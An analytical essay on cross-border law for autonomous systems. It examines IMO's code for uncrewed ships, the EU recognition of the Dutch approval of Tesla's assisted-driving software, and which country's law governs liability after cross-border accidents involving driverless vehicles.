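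The code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. Governments may extend it to smaller vessels as far as practicable, and Reach Remote 1 would probably be covered only if a government did so. The code applies only if the technology supports or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform, so more automation does not by itself bring a ship under it. It can apply to a single such function even when sailors on board handle the rest.

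The flag state's authorities run the approval process. The operator first writes a "concept of operations", which describes the ship, its area of operation, the split of tasks between people and software, and the international, national and local rules that apply on its routes. A risk assessment and tests follow. The authorities, or a private organisation acting for them, then survey the ship and issue a safety certificate. An attached record lists every approved control centre and every departure from the ordinary rules that the flag state has authorised.

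The approval also fixes the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, such as limits on wind, traffic and the quality of its data link. If the ship leaves these conditions, it must enter a "fallback state" that its designers have planned. If the fish freighter lost its link to Gdańsk, for example, it might slow down and anchor. The drone rules leave this decision to each designer, but a ship's flag state has to approve it before the ship sails.

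A human master remains responsible for the ship whatever the software is doing. The master may work ashore, but must be on the ship if anyone else is on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time. The master and the remote operators must be able to understand the system's reports, check its decisions and take over. The override for automated navigation must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. The ship must log enough data to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions. The operator must keep the logs for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state or accident investigators on request.

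Leite Neves da Luz thinks the main danger is what he calls a capability gap, where someone holds the title of master without the information, time or means to act. A master who has four seconds to understand an alarm is formally responsible but has too little time to respond. The code calls for "ample time" but doesn't specify how much.

IMO's voluntary code also gives Norway an argument against the Dutch objection about empty bridges. It allows a flag state to treat a control centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, a phrase taken from the STCW Convention. An officer in Gdańsk would then count as present for watchkeeping. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that the working group reconsidered this clause and reaffirmed it. However, a control centre in another country is very different from a chartroom a few steps from the helm, and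 a voluntary code cannot oblige the Netherlands to accept the comparison. Leite Neves da Luz doubts that the code is already among the "generally accepted" rules that Article 94 requires flag states to follow. The same doubt applies to Article 21(2).

The resolution adopting the code does little to settle the matter. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, worked from a draft that she says urged coastal states to let compliant ships into their territorial waters. The final text urges governments to "facilitate the safe operation" of such ships if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the code and with any additional measures necessary for safety within their jurisdictions. A coastal state could cite those additional measures to support its own rules, although a resolution cannot expand that state's powers under the convention.

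IMO reported that delegations were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for test voyages. Under the adopted code, the flag state issues them and specifies the area and period of testing. Norway could therefore certify trials off the Dutch coast. But a ship that sails back and forth to test its software is unlikely to count as making a continuous and expeditious passage, so the Netherlands could still forbid the trials in its territorial sea.

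### The duty to rescue

Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges flag states to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger at sea. The master may take account of serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. A master who controls a ship from shore with no one aboard has no crew or passengers to protect, so in rough weather the duty could be stricter than it is for a conventional ship.

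The duty to rescue is harder to carry out. If the uncrewed freighter comes across six people in a sinking dinghy, nobody aboard can throw them a line or lift an injured person over the rail. The code requires each ship to have a rescue plan, equipment that people can use safely without a crew, and a place where survivors can stay and talk to the control centre. It does not specify how someone too cold to climb would get aboard. The International Maritime Rescue Federation has complained that important technical questions remain unanswered, according to Hill Dickinson, which adds that the ship's sensors might be good at finding people in the water.

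A flag state should not certify a ship for waters where it would predictably have to leave people behind. Relaying a distress call and standing by is valuable, and may be all that anyone can reasonably expect of a small vessel. But if a large freighter far from other traffic did only that, people could drown while it stood by.

### From a voluntary code to a binding one

Under IMO's timetable, work on a mandatory code starts in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. IMO reported that several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date. In *IMO MSC 111* (2026), DNV, a classification society that surveys ships, gives 2032 as the earliest date.

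Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from ships that use the code. The working group ran out of time to design the phase in May, so it left the task to the committee's next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, the phase had no agreed framework. DNV notes that IMO need not complete the phase before adopting the binding rules, so the rules could come before the evidence. Leite Neves da Luz wants the trials to cover failed overrides, poor connections and handovers between control centres, which would reveal more than a count of voyages without accidents.

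A mandatory code would change the argument over Article 21(2). SOLAS covers almost all of the world's merchant tonnage, so once the code was part of it, it would be hard to deny that the code's standards were generally accepted. Coastal states could then enforce those standards against passing ships but could not require a crew where the code did not.

### Sensors and innocent passage

A ship without a lookout depends on cameras, radar and other sensors, and sends much of what they record ashore. Friedman argues that this could endanger the ship's right of innocent passage, even if nobody intends to gather intelligence. Under Article 19, passage is not innocent if a ship collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security.

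This is difficult to apply to accidental recording, because the article refers to an act "aimed at" collecting such information. Conventional ships also carry radar and cameras, and nobody thinks that switching them on ends their right of passage. But Article 19 also excludes surveys and any activity without "a direct bearing on passage". Filming a fishing boat to avoid it clearly has such a bearing, while selling the footage afterwards does not.

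The logging rules make Friedman's concern more serious than it first appears. On its way to Zeebrugge, the freighter could pass Den Helder, the Dutch navy's main base. Its operator would have to keep any navigation data needed for the complete record for at least 30 days and give it to Norway on request. The Netherlands is unlikely to mind, but a coastal state on bad terms with the flag state might. That state could not tell from the shore what happens to the data, so it would have to trust the operator or stop the ship on suspicion. Blurring or deleting images that navigation does not need would be better than treating every camera as a spying device.

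### The control room in Gdańsk

Under the IMO's code, Norway certifies the control centre in Gdańsk as well as the ship. A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it steers, issued by that ship's flag state. If the centre also steered ships flagged in Liberia and Singapore, three governments would certify it, and all three would have to approve a joint plan for its watches. Poland, the host state, has no role in this under the code, although Polish law still governs the building, the employment contracts and the working hours.

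Under the code, if Norway withdraws a certificate because operators keep falling asleep, it should review the other certificates it has issued for that room. But it does not have to warn Liberia or Singapore, whose ships the same tired people may be steering.

Norwegian officials need Poland's permission to inspect a room on Polish soil, as Halog and Margat point out. But Norway can make the certificate conditional on regular surveys and have a private classification society carry them out with the company's agreement. An operator that refuses entry loses the certificate. This works for routine checks but may fail after a serious accident, when the company may prefer losing the certificate to opening its files. Norway then needs the Polish authorities to force a search.

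Suppose the operator in Gdańsk does fall asleep, and the freighter sinks a Danish trawler 40 miles off Jutland. Article 97 applies there as it does on the high seas. If the operator counts as a person in the service of the ship, only Norway and the operator's own country may prosecute for the collision. Poland could therefore prosecute a Polish operator. If the operator were Filipino, Poland could only help Norway or the Philippines prosecute, even though the suspect, the console and the witnesses are all in Gdańsk.

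If Article 97 does not cover remote operators, the reasoning in *Lotus* applies again. Denmark could prosecute because people died on a Danish ship, and Poland because the operator was negligent in Poland. That would make it easier to find a willing prosecutor, but the operator might face several trials for one mistake. The broader reading, under which Article 97 covers remote operators, is more convincing because the article's words do not require the person to be on board and its purpose is to prevent such repeated trials. States could still agree to let the host state prosecute as well.

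The host state can change during a voyage. The code allows one centre to hand control to another, so a night shift in Manila could take over from Gdańsk while the ship stays in the same waters. The current control location must be clear on board and in the centre, but the code does not require the ship to broadcast it, so the crew of a damaged trawler would not know which country's police to call.

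### Flags of convenience and inspection in port

The main objection to the law of the flag is that shipowners can choose the flag. Some states run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships and compete for them with low taxes and light requirements. Critics, especially seafarers' unions, call these flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register well over a third of the world's merchant tonnage. An owner who dislikes one regulator can move to another, and the requirement of a genuine link between ship and state has done little to stop this.

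The objection is stronger for crewless ships because the code leaves so much to the flag state's judgement. The flag state decides whether the ordinary rules are impracticable, how many people must be on watch, and whether the ship can skip whole chapters of technical requirements. A lenient register could approve one operator for five ships, despite the risk of fatigue. There would also be no sailors on board to complain to a union or an inspector when the ship reached port.

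A false flag is a different problem, since the ship claims a nationality it does not have. IMO's database listed 587 such ships in November 2026, up from the 529 its Legal Committee noted in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). A ship registered in Panama is under a real authority, however strict or lax, but no state is answerable for a ship with forged papers, and that ship's control room could not hold a valid certificate.

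Port states usually respond to flags of convenience by inspecting ships. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, which covers Canada and most of Europe, inspectors board foreign ships, check that they comply with international treaties and detain those that are unsafe. They also rank flags by their ships' records and inspect ships under low-ranked flags more often. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both open registers, have spent years on the memorandum's white list of good performers, so an open-register flag is weak evidence that a particular ship is unsafe.

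Port inspection works better for rusty hulls and missing lifeboats than for remote control. A Belgian inspector who boards the freighter in Zeebrugge can examine its certificates, sensors and logs, but cannot see whether a remote operator in Gdańsk is awake. Belgium also cannot detain a foreign ship just for not following a voluntary code, unless it has made compliance a condition of entering the port. If it does, owners face the risk Penningtons Manches Cooper describe, that a ship certified under one flag breaches the requirements of a port elsewhere.

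Poland could fill part of this gap by inspecting control rooms on its territory whatever flags their ships fly, as Belgium inspects ships in its harbours. It needs no permission from Norway or Liberia to enter a building in Gdańsk. But it would first have to write the code's standards for control rooms into Polish law, and an operator who objected could move the consoles to another country far more easily than a shipping company could stop using a port.

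## Approved in one country, driven in another: recognition of vehicles

A car driven abroad is subject to two countries' rules. An approval authority in one country decides whether the car's brakes, lights and software are safe enough, and each country the car enters decides how fast it may go and when it may overtake. When Belgium recognises a Dutch approval, it accepts the Dutch test of the car, but Belgian speed limits still apply and Belgian police can fine a driver who breaks them.

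This division was easier to maintain when approval mostly concerned hardware such as headlamps, which work the same way under any speed limit. Software that steers, overtakes and chooses a speed has to apply traffic rules itself, so the authority that approves it is also judging how well it will follow the law, including in countries whose laws the authority knows less well.

### The UN regulations on vehicles

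The EU states, Japan, South Korea and Australia, among others, belong to a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approval. Each member chooses which of the UN's technical regulations to apply and must accept approvals that other members issue under those regulations. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a separate 1998 agreement, which produces common standards but does not require members to accept each other's approvals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the authorities check them afterwards.

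UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car on motorways while the person in the driver's seat looks away. It requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. A car that crosses a border therefore keeps its technical approval but must switch to the local traffic rules.

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a broader draft regulation covering automated driving systems, including those in vehicles without a driver. Its parent body planned to vote on the draft in June. The 1958 agreement gives states six months to object to a new regulation, so this one cannot take effect before early 2027. A state that applied it would have to accept another member's approval of a driverless car's technology. The state could still refuse to let the car drive itself on its roads, because that permission comes from national traffic law.

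### The driver that every vehicle must have

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most of Europe, requires states to admit foreign vehicles that meet its technical conditions. It also requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic and international technical regulations and with domestic legislation on how such systems may operate. The article has effect only in the territory of the state where those domestic rules apply.

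Suppose a car is legally driving itself along a German motorway towards Liège while its owner reads. Once it enters Belgium, German law no longer satisfies the treaty's requirement for a driver, so the owner has to take over driving unless Belgian law also permits the system. Belgium may still have to accept the German approval of the technology, so the car can lawfully have the system installed there even if using it is illegal.

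Tesla's software avoids this problem because a human remains the driver throughout. Its difficulties at the border come from the technical approval.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's software

The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) describes the 10 April approval as falling under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Every state applying that regulation would have had to accept the Dutch decision if the software had met it in full, but parts of the software go beyond the existing rules. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, the driver does not have to be physically involved in driving at all times, for example, and the car may adapt its speed to surrounding traffic when it cannot determine the speed limit with certainty. Some rules were also written for separate functions and fit poorly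 with a single system that does everything.

RDW therefore used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology provides at least the level of safety and environmental protection that the existing rules require. A national authority can grant a provisional approval while the European Commission seeks the agreement of the member states, and other member states may recognise that approval or wait. RDW notes that Ford had already obtained an Article 39 approval for its hands-off motorway system.

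RDW says it checked Tesla's safety claims about the software itself. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff tested for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW also required Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of annually. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

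Driving 24 million kilometres without a death is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary drivers would usually cover that distance without a death too. The record is long enough to expose a system that crashed constantly, but too short to show whether the software makes fatal crashes rarer. It also reflects the software and an attentive driver together, in the first weeks, before most drivers could become complacent.

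### Recognition one state at a time

Tesla expected Germany, France and Italy to recognise the approval within four to eight weeks, according to The Next Web. Smaller states recognised it first, starting with Lithuania and then Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. ETSC (2026) dates the Belgian and Danish recognitions to 10 June, while Basenor, the vendor's blog, gives 11 June for Belgium and 9 June for Denmark.

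Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia and Slovakia followed between mid-June and October, and Latvia in October. Finland recognised the approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Italy became the first large state to recognise it when it gave provisional approval on 20 November, as C-Level Folha's *Itália permite carros autônomos da Tesla antes de aprovação na União Europeia* (2026) reported. That brought the total to twelve countries, including the Netherlands, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026).

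Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval by 7 October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), although some vendors have suggested otherwise on their blogs. The German transport minister preferred a decision for the whole EU and said that Germany would consider acting alone if that failed.

The twelve countries form several unconnected areas. A driver can keep the software on from Amsterdam to Brussels, from Tallinn to Vilnius, from Prague to Bratislava, or from Zagreb through Slovenia to Trieste. Denmark and Finland have no land border with any of the others. A Dutch owner driving to Milan has to steer through Germany and Switzerland, or through France, before turning the software back on in Italy.

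The car uses its location to determine which country's settings apply. Basenor, citing Tesla, reports that on the way into a country that has not approved the software, the car notifies the driver in advance and then hands over control. The handover is fairly easy because the driver should already be watching the road with hands free to take the wheel. But Traficom points out that even an attentive driver first has to get their hands onto a steering wheel that may be turning.

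The border can also be a bad place for the software to hand control back to the driver. Sweden has not recognised the approval, and its border with Denmark crosses the Øresund Bridge. A car that kept steering itself until the border would hand over control high above the sea, in traffic, with nowhere convenient to stop. The law sets the last point at which the software may drive, so the manufacturer should choose a safer, earlier point for the handover, in this case before the bridge.

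### The dispute over speed

The most prominent objection to the software concerned Speed Offset, a setting with which drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so that it could drive at 150 km/h where the limit was 100. The car did not automatically use the whole margin, because it also adapted to traffic and conditions. Traficom noted that in Finland the car could not exceed the 120 km/h maximum on motorways.

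Tesla had two reasons for the setting. The software sometimes misreads the limit, and a car wrongly held to 50 on a faster road could become an obstacle. A car that keeps to the limit may also disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. The first reason supports letting the driver correct the car, which any driver can do with the accelerator, but it is a poor reason for a standing permission to drive 50% over the limit. Traficom accepted that the setting gave useful flexibility but observed that it also enabled deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland.

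World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* describes a letter of 30 April from Sweden's transport administration. The administration objected that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits could undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits. It recommended a vote against Tesla's software unless the company removed the setting that allows speeding. Danish officials answered that the driver is responsible for keeping to the limit. Estonia gave a similar reason for recognising the approval, though it shared the concern about speeding.

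The Danish answer is legally correct. Approving a car that can exceed the speed limit does not raise the limit, and most cars can exceed it. But an ordinary car speeds because the driver presses the accelerator or sets the cruise control too high. Tesla's software recognised the limit and then set a speed above it, within a margin the driver had chosen earlier. The approval authority treated this as a feature of the vehicle, while the resulting speeding was the driver's offence under traffic law. Neither the approval authority nor the traffic police were accountable for the combination. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argued that the feature should have failed the technical test as well.

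Germany and Tesla agreed on a 10% speed margin in talks in September, according to Stan. RDW approved the change for Europe in early November, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the highest setting fell from 150 to 110 km/h. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). Tesla renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving because German officials considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading.

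A 10% margin still allows speeds above the legal limit. It may fall within the tolerance some police forces allow, but that tolerance differs between countries and exists mainly to cover measurement error. It would have been better to set the margin at zero and let the driver override it with the accelerator.

RDW, the Dutch authority, decided that its existing approval still covered the revised software and informed the nine other countries that had recognised the approval by then. Its assessment therefore also applied to cars in Latvia and Croatia. This update made the cars more cautious, but if a later one made them less cautious, those countries would want more than notification.

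### The vote on 15 December

An EU committee of national vehicle authorities, the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, may vote on Tesla's software on 15 December. The Commission had postponed a meeting planned for 1 December, and two earlier meetings ended without a vote. According to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can receive EU-wide approval.

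Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 4 December the French transport minister announced that France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France had been one of the main critics and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

The population threshold is harder to reach than the required number of states. The twelve countries that have approved the software contain about 29% of the EU's population. Adding France and Germany would bring the total to 14 states and about 62% of the population. Spain, Poland or Romania could then bring the total past both thresholds, but a single small state would leave the population too low. This assumes that every country that recognised the approval votes for it, which is not certain. Estonia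 had recognised it but had not decided how to vote when World Auto Forum published its account in June.

A yes vote would make the exemption valid everywhere in the EU. Even if Sweden voted against it, it could no longer keep the software off its roads just by withholding recognition, though Swedish speed limits would still apply. If the committee rejects the application, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and so will the national recognitions based on it, according to the Danish road authority. Drivers from Helsinki to Rome would lose a function they may have been paying for every month.

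The vote on one company's product also matters to other manufacturers. Traficom explains that if the Commission authorises the exemption, the Commission must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which takes about two years. After that, any manufacturer can use them.

### Whether one regulator should decide for all

The first argument for recognition is that it avoids testing the same software 27 times. A second authority would learn something by repeating RDW's 3,000 hours of testing, but a twentieth would learn very little. Only about 6,500 cars in Finland, or 0.24% of its passenger cars, could use the software, so Finland could hardly justify that much testing. Without recognition, small countries would either wait for years or approve software they had not properly examined.

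ETSC objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a single national approval could open cities and rural roads across Europe to hands-off driving. A manufacturer can choose which national authority to approach, and that authority comes under pressure. Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000, according to emails that Reuters obtained and Lambert describes in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026). The review lasted a year and a half, which suggests that RDW mostly did not yield, but other countries have to judge this from outside.

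They also have to judge the evidence. Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given regulators safety figures that independent researchers called misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, and that RDW denied Tesla had misled it. RDW may well be right, since it had its own data. But it says commercial confidentiality prevents it from publishing everything, so the public can't check whether it is right.

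In 2016 German investigators concluded that some Fiat Chrysler diesel cars switched off their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed. Under the rules at the time, Germany could not withdraw Italy's approval and had to take its complaint to the European Commission. The present regulation, adopted after the diesel scandals, lets the Commission test vehicles itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers. These powers help less with faults that tests are unlikely to reveal, such as a rare software mistake on an unfamiliar road.

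Local conditions are the best reason for a country to review another country's approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked whether anyone had tested the software in other member states, and how RDW knew it was equally safe there. The Netherlands is flat, with busy cycle paths and good road markings. Traficom worried about overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view, and about a car suddenly losing grip on ice. Denmark's motoring association found what it called a serious error in the software's behaviour, but the Danish road authority still gave provisional approval.

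Finland handled recognition well. Traficom spent about seven months reviewing the Dutch documents without repeating the tests, questioned RDW and Tesla about Finnish roads, and recognised the approval a week after RDW had announced the lower speed margin. The EU's drone rules divide the work in much the same way, with the second country checking only whether the safety measures suit local conditions. Cars would benefit from a similar local check, with a deadline so that no country could use it to block a product indefinitely.

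Someone also has to monitor the cars after approval. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse safety reports for the countries that adopted its approval. According to ETSC, RDW answered that if a situation arose in one of those countries, it would discuss it with the authorities there. That is a weak commitment for a system whose faults would affect every car running the same software. ETSC wants independent investigations like those after aviation incidents. A country that recognises a foreign approval should at least insist on receiving the monthly reports.

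### Trucks and taxis with nobody to take over

Handing control back to the driver at a border is harder when the driver has been doing less. Regulation 157 lets the person in the driver's seat look away, so the car has to alert them to take over, normally at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires an earlier warning, so that the car can stop before reaching them if nobody responds. Manufacturers should treat a national border as one of these events.

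A driverless taxi has no driver who can take over. Germany has allowed such vehicles since 2021, but only within operating areas that the authorities approve and with a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. A taxi approved for Kehl would also need French permission to carry a passenger over the Rhine bridge to Strasbourg. Without it, the taxi would have to let the passenger out on the German side. The EU's 2022 rules for approving driverless vehicles leave member states free to regulate how those vehicles operate in traffic.

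The United States has the same problem between its states. Federal law sets vehicle safety standards, while the states decide who or what may drive on their roads. Texas and Arizona have allowed trucks without a driver, but for years California barred driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more from public roads, even for testing. Under those rules, a truck driving itself from Dallas to Los Angeles would have needed a human driver at the California border. An operator can plan for this by having a driver board at a depot near the border. The truck must not set off on the assumption that permission will arrive on the way, because a 36-tonne vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder is itself a hazard.

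### Chinese software and visiting cars

Recognition is based on the assumption that a country objects to a foreign product because it might be unsafe, so a good enough test can resolve the objection. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce published a rule that bans the import and sale of passenger cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control, however well the cars perform in driving tests. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and a ban on connectivity hardware with model year 2030. The department feared that a foreign government could collect data through the cars or take control of them remotely.

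The rule, as published, contains little about visitors. Its bans on complete cars apply to companies that build them in the United States or import them for sale there. Someone from Windsor, Ontario, who drives a Chinese car to Detroit for dinner is doing neither. Separate federal rules let non-residents bring in a foreign car for personal use for up to a year, even if it does not meet American safety standards. A visitor could therefore legally drive a model in Detroit that is illegal to sell there.

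This makes some sense if the danger depends on how many cars run the software, since software in a million American cars would give a hostile government far more power than software in a few thousand visiting ones. But a single visiting car can film a naval base, and the number of visiting cars may grow. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese-made electric cars a year at a reduced tariff.

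Extending the ban to visitors would be difficult. Border officers would have to know who wrote the software in each car, which they cannot tell from the number plate and the driver probably does not know. A Tesla owner can turn off the assisted steering at the border, but drivers usually cannot turn off a car's connection to its manufacturer.

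## Which law decides who pays after a cross-border accident

When a car that is permitted to drive in another country hits someone there, a court still has to decide who pays. The rules of conduct, such as speed limits and the duty to give way, come from the place of the accident, but the court may apply another country's rules of liability, which determine who must compensate whom, for which losses and how much.

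### *Babcock v. Jackson*

In September 1960 Georgia Babcock left Rochester, New York, for a weekend in Canada with two friends, William Jackson and his wife. In Ontario Jackson lost control of the car and hit a stone wall, seriously injuring Babcock. An Ontario statute barred non-paying passengers from suing the driver, while New York had no such rule. American courts had traditionally applied the law of the place of the accident, which would have ended the case.

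New York's highest court allowed the claim in 1963. All three people lived in New York, and Jackson kept and insured the car there. Ontario's statute was meant to stop passengers and drivers from colluding against insurers, and the court concluded that Ontario had no interest in whether a New York insurer paid a New York passenger. It said Ontario law would have governed a dispute about how carefully Jackson had driven, because Ontario makes the rules for its own roads.

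The division is practical because traffic works only if everyone on a road follows the same rules, wherever they live. Compensation mainly affects the people in the accident and their insurers, who may all be in another country. Some rules affect both conduct and compensation. For example, a law that makes owners pay regardless of fault also gives them a reason to maintain their cars, but courts generally treat it as a rule of liability.

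### A driverless taxi in Badajoz

Suppose a company in Elvas, Portugal, runs a driverless taxi that it registered in Portugal and bought there from a Swedish manufacturer. With permission from both countries, the taxi carries a passenger over the border to Badajoz, Spain. It fails to stop at a crossing and breaks the leg of a pedestrian on holiday from Cork, Ireland.

The pedestrian can sue in more than one country under EU rules, which *Cross-border traffic accidents in the EU* (Kadner Graziano, 2016) sets out for the European Parliament. The pedestrian can sue the operator in Portugal, where it is based, or in Spain, where the accident happened. The pedestrian can also sue the operator's insurer in Ireland, where the pedestrian lives, a right that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2007. The pedestrian can sue the manufacturer in Sweden or Spain, but usually not in Ireland.

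Each court uses its own country's rules to decide which country's law applies. Portugal, Sweden and Ireland use the EU's Rome II Regulation, which has applied since 2009. Spain uses two older treaties, the 1971 Hague Convention on traffic accidents and the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability.

A lot of money can depend on which law applies. Spanish law makes motorists liable for injuries without proof of fault, but it sets compensation using a fixed scale that may not cover a foreign victim's real losses. The victim normally has one year to claim. Irish law requires proof of negligence in a traffic claim, but it aims to compensate the full loss and gives the victim two years to claim.

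### The claim against the operator

Under Article 4 of Rome II, the law of the country where the direct damage occurs applies by default. In a crash, that is the country where the victim is injured, even if relatives abroad suffer as a result. If the victim and the person they are suing both habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court may depart from both rules if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, for example because the parties had a contract.

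The pedestrian lives in Ireland, the operator is in Portugal, and they had no earlier dealings. A Portuguese or Irish court would therefore apply Spanish law. The taxi's passenger did have a contract with the operator, so the law governing that contract could also govern the passenger's injury claim.

A Spanish court would use the 1971 convention, which also starts with the place of the accident but makes its exceptions depend on where vehicles are registered. If only one vehicle is involved and it is registered in another state, that state's law governs claims by passengers, except those who live in the state of the accident. It governs a pedestrian's claim only if the pedestrian lives in the state of registration. If several vehicles are involved, these exceptions apply only if all of them are registered in the same foreign state. The pedestrian from Cork does not live in Portugal, so the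 Spanish court would apply Spanish law too.

The Swiss motor insurers' bureau (NBI-NGF) explains in *Hague Convention* that the convention treats each victim separately. A passenger from Elvas could therefore claim under Portuguese law while the pedestrian claims under Spanish law. But if the pedestrian might share the blame, Spanish law would apply to both claims.

The two instruments lead to the same law for the pedestrian's claim, but small changes in the facts can change that. If the pedestrian lived in Portugal, both would lead to Portuguese law, Rome II because the parties are both based there and the convention because the taxi is registered there. If the taxi had also scraped a parked Spanish car, Rome II would still lead to Portuguese law, but the convention would lead to Spanish law. Courts count even a parked car as involved in the accident, since its owner may have parked it badly.

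Kadner Graziano compares the convention and Rome II in four accidents based on real cases. In three of them, two countries' courts would each apply the other country's law. In one, an Austrian car carrying passengers who lived in Austria hit a stationary Italian car in Italy. An Austrian court would use the convention and apply Italian law, but an Italian court would use Rome II and apply Austrian law.

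Kadner Graziano then replaces the drivers' mistakes with software failures and finds that the governing law stays the same in each case, because neither instrument's rules depend on what caused the crash. The 1971 convention mentions a "driver", but its main connecting factors are where the accident happened, where the vehicles are registered and where the victims live, none of which depends on there being a driver.

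### Local traffic rules under a foreign law

If the pedestrian lived in Portugal, a Portuguese court would decide the claim under Portuguese law, but it would still need to know whether the taxi had to stop at a Spanish crossing. Under Article 17 of Rome II, a court judging the operator's behaviour must consider, where appropriate and "as a matter of fact", the safety and conduct rules in force where and when the event giving rise to liability occurred. The judge treats the Spanish traffic code as a fact about what careful behaviour required in Badajoz, not as the governing law, and applies Portuguese law to decide what follows from a breach. The 1971 convention also requires courts to consider local traffic and safety rules, whatever law governs liability.

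*Law Applicable to Liability for Damages Due to Traffic Accidents* (Swierczynski and Żarnowiec, 2020) interprets "rules of safety and conduct" as any regulation related to safety. On that reading, a condition in the taxi's Spanish permit, such as a lower speed in heavy rain, would also count. Breaking the condition would be evidence of carelessness, but an operator that complied might still have to pay, because many European laws hold operators liable even without fault.

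Article 17 fits manufacturers less well. The event that gave rise to the liability could be a design error in an office in Sweden, and Swedish traffic rules are no help in judging what a taxi should do at a Spanish crossing. The 1973 convention lets courts consider the safety rules of the country where the product entered the market, which for this taxi is Portugal. Neither text clearly directs courts to Spanish rules. A sensible court would still accept that a buyer can expect a taxi that the manufacturer offers for use in Spain to obey Spanish traffic rules.

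### The claim against the manufacturer

A manufacturer does not know where its cars will crash, and the victim may have no link to that country except the accident. Article 5 of Rome II therefore puts the place of the accident near the bottom of its list. Unless the parties have agreed on a law, the court goes through these steps:

1. If the manufacturer and the victim habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies.
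2. Otherwise, the law of the victim's country applies if the product was on the market there.
3. Failing that, the law of the country where someone acquired the product applies if it was on the market there.
4. Failing that, the law of the country where the damage occurred applies if the product was on the market there.

Sales of the same type of product in the country concerned are enough. If the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen such sales there, the law of its own country applies instead. This defence should rarely succeed. Kadner Graziano found no published European case from before Rome II in which a court held that a defendant could not have foreseen injury in the country where it occurred. As with Article 4, the whole list can be displaced if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

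If the Swedish company sells the same type of taxi in Ireland, a Swedish court would apply Irish law. If it does not, the third step leads to the law of Portugal, where the operator bought the taxi. Kadner Graziano thinks that this step should not apply to bystanders, who bought nothing, and would go straight to the place of injury. Spanish law would then govern the pedestrian's claim if the company sells such taxis in Spain.

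Driverless taxis also make it unclear what counts as marketing a car. In a product liability case, the Court of Justice held that a product enters circulation when it is offered to the public for use or consumption. But a taxi company may offer the public only rides, in cars that the manufacturer never sells to private buyers. The regulation does not settle whether running a fleet service in Ireland counts as marketing the car there, though it would be reasonable to treat it that way, since the manufacturer profits from the car's use on Irish roads.

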